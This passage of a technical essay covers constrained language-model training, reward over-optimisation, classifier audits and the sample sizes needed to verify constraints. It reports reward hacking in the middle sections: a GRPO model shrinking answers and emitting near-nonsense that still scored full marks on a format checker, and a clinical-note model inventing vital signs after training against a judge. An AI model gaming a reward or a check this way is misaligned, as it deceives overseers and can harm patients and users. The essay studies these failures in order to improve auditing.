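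An alternative, envelope sampling, starts from the model that training against the judge would produce and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. With 256 labels chosen this way, the error rate fell to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws this way, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

Labels on the trained model's outputs have the opposite problem, because successful training removes the failures that a classifier should catch. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied maths answers that had to be correct and in a required format. They measured how often a perfect format checker would rank a successful answer above an unsuccessful one, counting ties as half. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the model improved. By then 96% of the unsuccessful answers had the right format but the wrong result, which a format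 checker can't distinguish from successes.

A developer who saw this fall might retrain a classifier that was working correctly. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each classifier on examples that lack the property it detects, and keeping such examples in the retraining data. For the biographies, that means keeping a labelled set that includes many men, even if the current model rarely writes about them.

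### When a higher score makes outputs worse

A learned reward has errors too, and training can exploit them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimisation as what happens when pursuing a stand-in for the true objective "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse".

An exact I-projection with a single yes-or-no feature can't produce this rise and later fall in average quality, because it changes only the proportions of flagged and unflagged texts and leaves the distribution within each group the same. Average quality therefore changes linearly with the target, and it falls from the start if flagged texts are worse.

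It can with a graded score. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are poor and score 0, 39.9% are good and score 1, and 0.1% are nonsense that happens to score 2.

| Target for the average score | Multiplier λ | Good answers | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.401 (base model) | 0 | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | 89.1% | 5.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.0 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| 1.9 | 8.2 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

KL-regularised training with this score as the reward and β = 0.1 is equivalent to using a multiplier of 10, and only 1.8% of the resulting answers are good. A constraint does far better if the developer sets it at 1.0, but not much better at 1.9. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain regularity conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of the faulty score gets stronger, so there is at most one best stopping point.

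The multiplier λ also limits how much the exact I-projection can raise the probability of one output relative to another. Compared with the base model, the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp(λ times the difference in φ). In the example with the faulty classifier, λ is 1.59, so a flagged text becomes at most 4.9 times more likely relative to an unflagged one, however absurd it is. At a target of 1.5 in the table, nonsense becomes about 160,000 times more likely relative to a poor answer. A reward with the same λ has the same limit. A constraint has the advantage that λ grows no larger than the target requires, but this advantage disappears when the target is extreme.

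Capping the score also helps. If nonsense could score no more than 1, it would stay 400 times rarer than good answers at any λ.

A trained network can violate the limit because it only approximates the I-projection. *LIFT* (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO against a program that checked rules about wording and punctuation, but not whether the answer addressed the question. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 18 over 390 steps. By the end, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. One prompt asked for quotations nested three levels deep, and the model got full marks for an answer that began as a string of numbers and quotation marks. An exact I-projection onto passing answers would have raised the probability of every passing answer, including the sensible ones, by the same factor.

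A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such problems either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that a small change can concentrate probability on a flaw the base model already shows, while a large one can move the model in a direction where the score is accurate.

### Can a threshold prevent over-optimisation?

If raising a score helps only up to a point, a developer could find that point and use it as the target. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-2 and everyday dialogue in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent. They used an average of other text-quality metrics in place of the true objective. As training raised either score, this average rose and then fell.

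The best method kept the model as close as possible to the original while holding both scores at the values where the true metric peaked. This is the I-projection problem with a network in place of an arbitrary distribution. The method beat ordinary reward training with a KL penalty and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The right thresholds also depended on each other, so finding the peak for each score separately wasn't enough.

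A later test on a larger model was less encouraging. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Alpaca-7B against small reward models and judged the results with a larger one, which they treated as the ground truth. The constrained method kept the small reward model's score near its threshold, but the larger model's score kept changing. Many output distributions have the same average score, and an imperfectly trained network can drift among them.

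The drift matters because the reward model is less reliable on less familiar outputs. In the same study, the small reward models agreed with the large one on 75.9% of comparisons when responses used only tokens that the reward model's training data supported in that context. Agreement fell to 58.1% for other responses; guessing would give 50% in either case. Dai, Chen and colleagues got better results by penalising unfamiliar tokens directly, and both scores then rose together for all three sizes of small reward model.

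So the 2024 result applies to one small setting, and keeping the score at a threshold hasn't proved sufficient in general. Finding the threshold also requires the true metric, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge. They reduced the computation needed by searching for thresholds during a single training run, but someone still has to measure what the score is supposed to represent. A developer who sets a target for a classifier's count needs the same kind of outside check.

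### How many samples a check needs

One harmful output proves that a model has broken a rule against harmful outputs, but even ten biographies of men in a row don't prove that it has missed a target of 50% women. A model that meets the target exactly would produce only men in about one of every thousand sets of ten biographies.

For a share s and n independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(s(1 − s)/n). Near 50%, a margin of three percentage points requires about 1,070 samples, and a margin of one point requires about 9,600. Both sample sizes are small for a program that generates and classifies text automatically.

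More samples don't correct a faulty classifier. In the first example, the classifier would still flag 50% of a billion biographies, even though the true share is 25%. Estimating the true share to within three percentage points takes about 790 human labels on a random sample. About 450 are enough if the developer first sorts the texts with the classifier and takes about three quarters of the labels from the flagged group.

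Checking for rare harms takes far more samples. If the rate of harm is r, the chance of seeing none in n samples is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so finding no harm in n samples shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no harm in any of them.

A model can meet this limit and still fail the test. If its true rate is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, there is a 26% chance that 3 million samples contain at least one harmful output. The developer would then need about 4.7 million samples in total, with no second harmful output. If the classifier catches only 80% of harmful outputs, the original test needs 3.75 million samples instead of 3 million. If it also wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, people have to review more than 3,000 harmless outputs.

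Checking many constraints makes a mistake more likely. With 100 constraints and a 95% interval for each, about five intervals will miss the true value even if the model satisfies every constraint. To be 95% confident in all 100 intervals at once, the developer can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which means using a 99.95% interval for each.

| Check | One constraint | 100 constraints on the same outputs |
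|---|---|---|
| Share near 50%, margin of 3 points | 1,070 samples | 3,370 samples |
| Rate of harm below one in a million | 3 million clean samples | 7.6 million clean samples |

The increase is small because the same outputs can be used to check every constraint. Constraints on 100 separate prompts would each need their own outputs, in total 337,000 for the shares and 760 million for the harms. Checking a share within a small group also takes many outputs. If scientists make up 1% of biographies, checking the share of women among them to within three points takes about 107,000 biographies.

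All these figures assume independent samples. An auditor learns little about other prompts from ten thousand answers to the same ten. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) adds that nobody outside the company behind a closed model can verify that its samples are independent, even if every request starts a new session.

Whether a model passes also depends on how the developer words the test. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a coding model to ask users no more than a stated average number of questions per problem. They counted a model as compliant unless the data showed at the 5% significance level that it exceeded its budget. One model with a budget of 0.75 asked an average of 0.782 questions over 417 problems and passed. This rule is easier to pass when there are fewer test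 problems. A stricter rule would require the upper confidence bound to be below the budget. The first model would fail that rule, and a second model that averaged 0.719 would narrowly fail it too.

### When a verified constraint lapses

A check covers one model with one set of prompts and one set of sampling settings. Each of these can change afterwards.

Rajput and Vogelstein gave their model a budget of 0.25 questions per problem. It asked exactly 0.25 on average over 52 validation problems, but 0.417 over the 417 test problems. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because an average over 52 problems can easily be off by 0.1, and they had used those same problems to select a version of the model that met the budget. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), models that met their targets for correct answers on the training set showed only a small shift on test data.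 Smith and colleagues found that gender balance sometimes worsened for professions they had left out of training.

A few extra words in the prompt can change the shares much more. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 50 times to name the best music album ever, and 90% of the answers were *The Dark Side of the Moon*. When the prompt gave the user's nationality as American, its share fell to 36% and *Abbey Road* became the most common answer. *Abbey Road* also overtook it as the user's stated age rose from 60 to 70.

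Sampling temperature changes the shares, because a temperature of T raises each next token's probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Suppose one token decides whether a biography is about a woman or a man, and the probability of a woman is 40% at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it falls to 31%, and at T = 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, it falls to zero. A 50% probability stays at 50% for any T above zero, but at T = 0 every sample gives the same result. Rajput and Vogelstein trained at a temperature of 0.8 and tested at zero, so they tested a different distribution from the one they had constrained.

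Higher temperatures can break limits on harm by making rare harmful answers much more likely. If one token decides between a refusal and a harmful answer, and the harmful answer has a one-in-a-million chance at T = 1, its chance rises to about 24 in a million at T = 1.3 and one in a thousand at T = 2. The measured effect on ordinary choices can be much smaller. In the album test, the leading album's share was 90% at T = 0.8 and 82% at T = 2, a difference of four answers out of 50, which could be chance.

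Later training can undo a constraint unless the developer keeps it in the objective. Suppose half of a model's biographies are about women, and a new reward happens to score every man's biography 0.1 higher. At β = 0.1, only 27% of the biographies are about women at the optimum.

Dandapanthula and colleagues measured a similar effect in a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Before further training, 1.6% of its notes contained three or more invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers revised a judge's instructions using eight labelled notes from the original model, then trained the model against that judge, which rewarded complete notes. After 128 updates, 19.8% of notes had three or more invented vital signs. The model would have met a 5% limit before this training but far exceeded it afterwards. When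 the eight labelled notes came from envelope sampling instead, the figure was 1.0%. Another AI model supplied the labels and judged the results, so physicians might have found different rates.

Developers should therefore repeat the check after any change to the model, its instructions or its sampling settings. Each repetition takes few samples for a share near 50%, but another 3 million for a limit of one in a million. In the latter case, developers have good reason to run smaller tests on the riskiest prompts between full checks.

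### What an auditor has to see

An outside auditor can check a constraint without knowing how the developer trained the model. The access needed to check a reward depends on the claim being checked.

| Claim | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Half of the biographies are about women. | Outputs, representative prompts and a reliable way to label the outputs |
| The model is the closest one to the base model that meets this target. | Also the probabilities that both models give to the outputs |
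| The reward scores a certain answer correctly. | The reward function and that answer |
| The model is the optimum for this reward at a stated β. | The reward function, β and the probabilities that both models give to the outputs |

The probabilities allow quite precise tests. Training to the optimum for a reward r must change the log-odds between any two outputs x and y for the same prompt by (r(x) − r(y))/β, so one clear exception disproves the claim that a model reached that optimum. In the model closest to the original that has half its biographies about women, the probabilities of all women's biographies must have grown by the same factor. A network will never pass these tests exactly, so the auditor must decide how large a deviation to accept.

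An auditor can find bad incentives, such as points for length, by reading the reward function. But how often the trained model does something also depends on the base model, on β and on how well training worked, so the auditor would still have to sample outputs to measure it.

An auditor needs only ordinary access to the model to sample its outputs, but still depends on the developer for some facts. Only the developer knows which prompts users send and in what proportions, and privacy may prevent it from releasing those records. The developer could instead run the auditor's classifier on real traffic and report the counts, but the auditor would have to trust those numbers. The auditor also needs assurance that the model being tested is the one users get, with the same instructions and temperature.

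The auditor should use a different classifier from the one used in training, and should check it against human labels, because training may have taught the model to produce the texts that the developer's classifier gets wrong.
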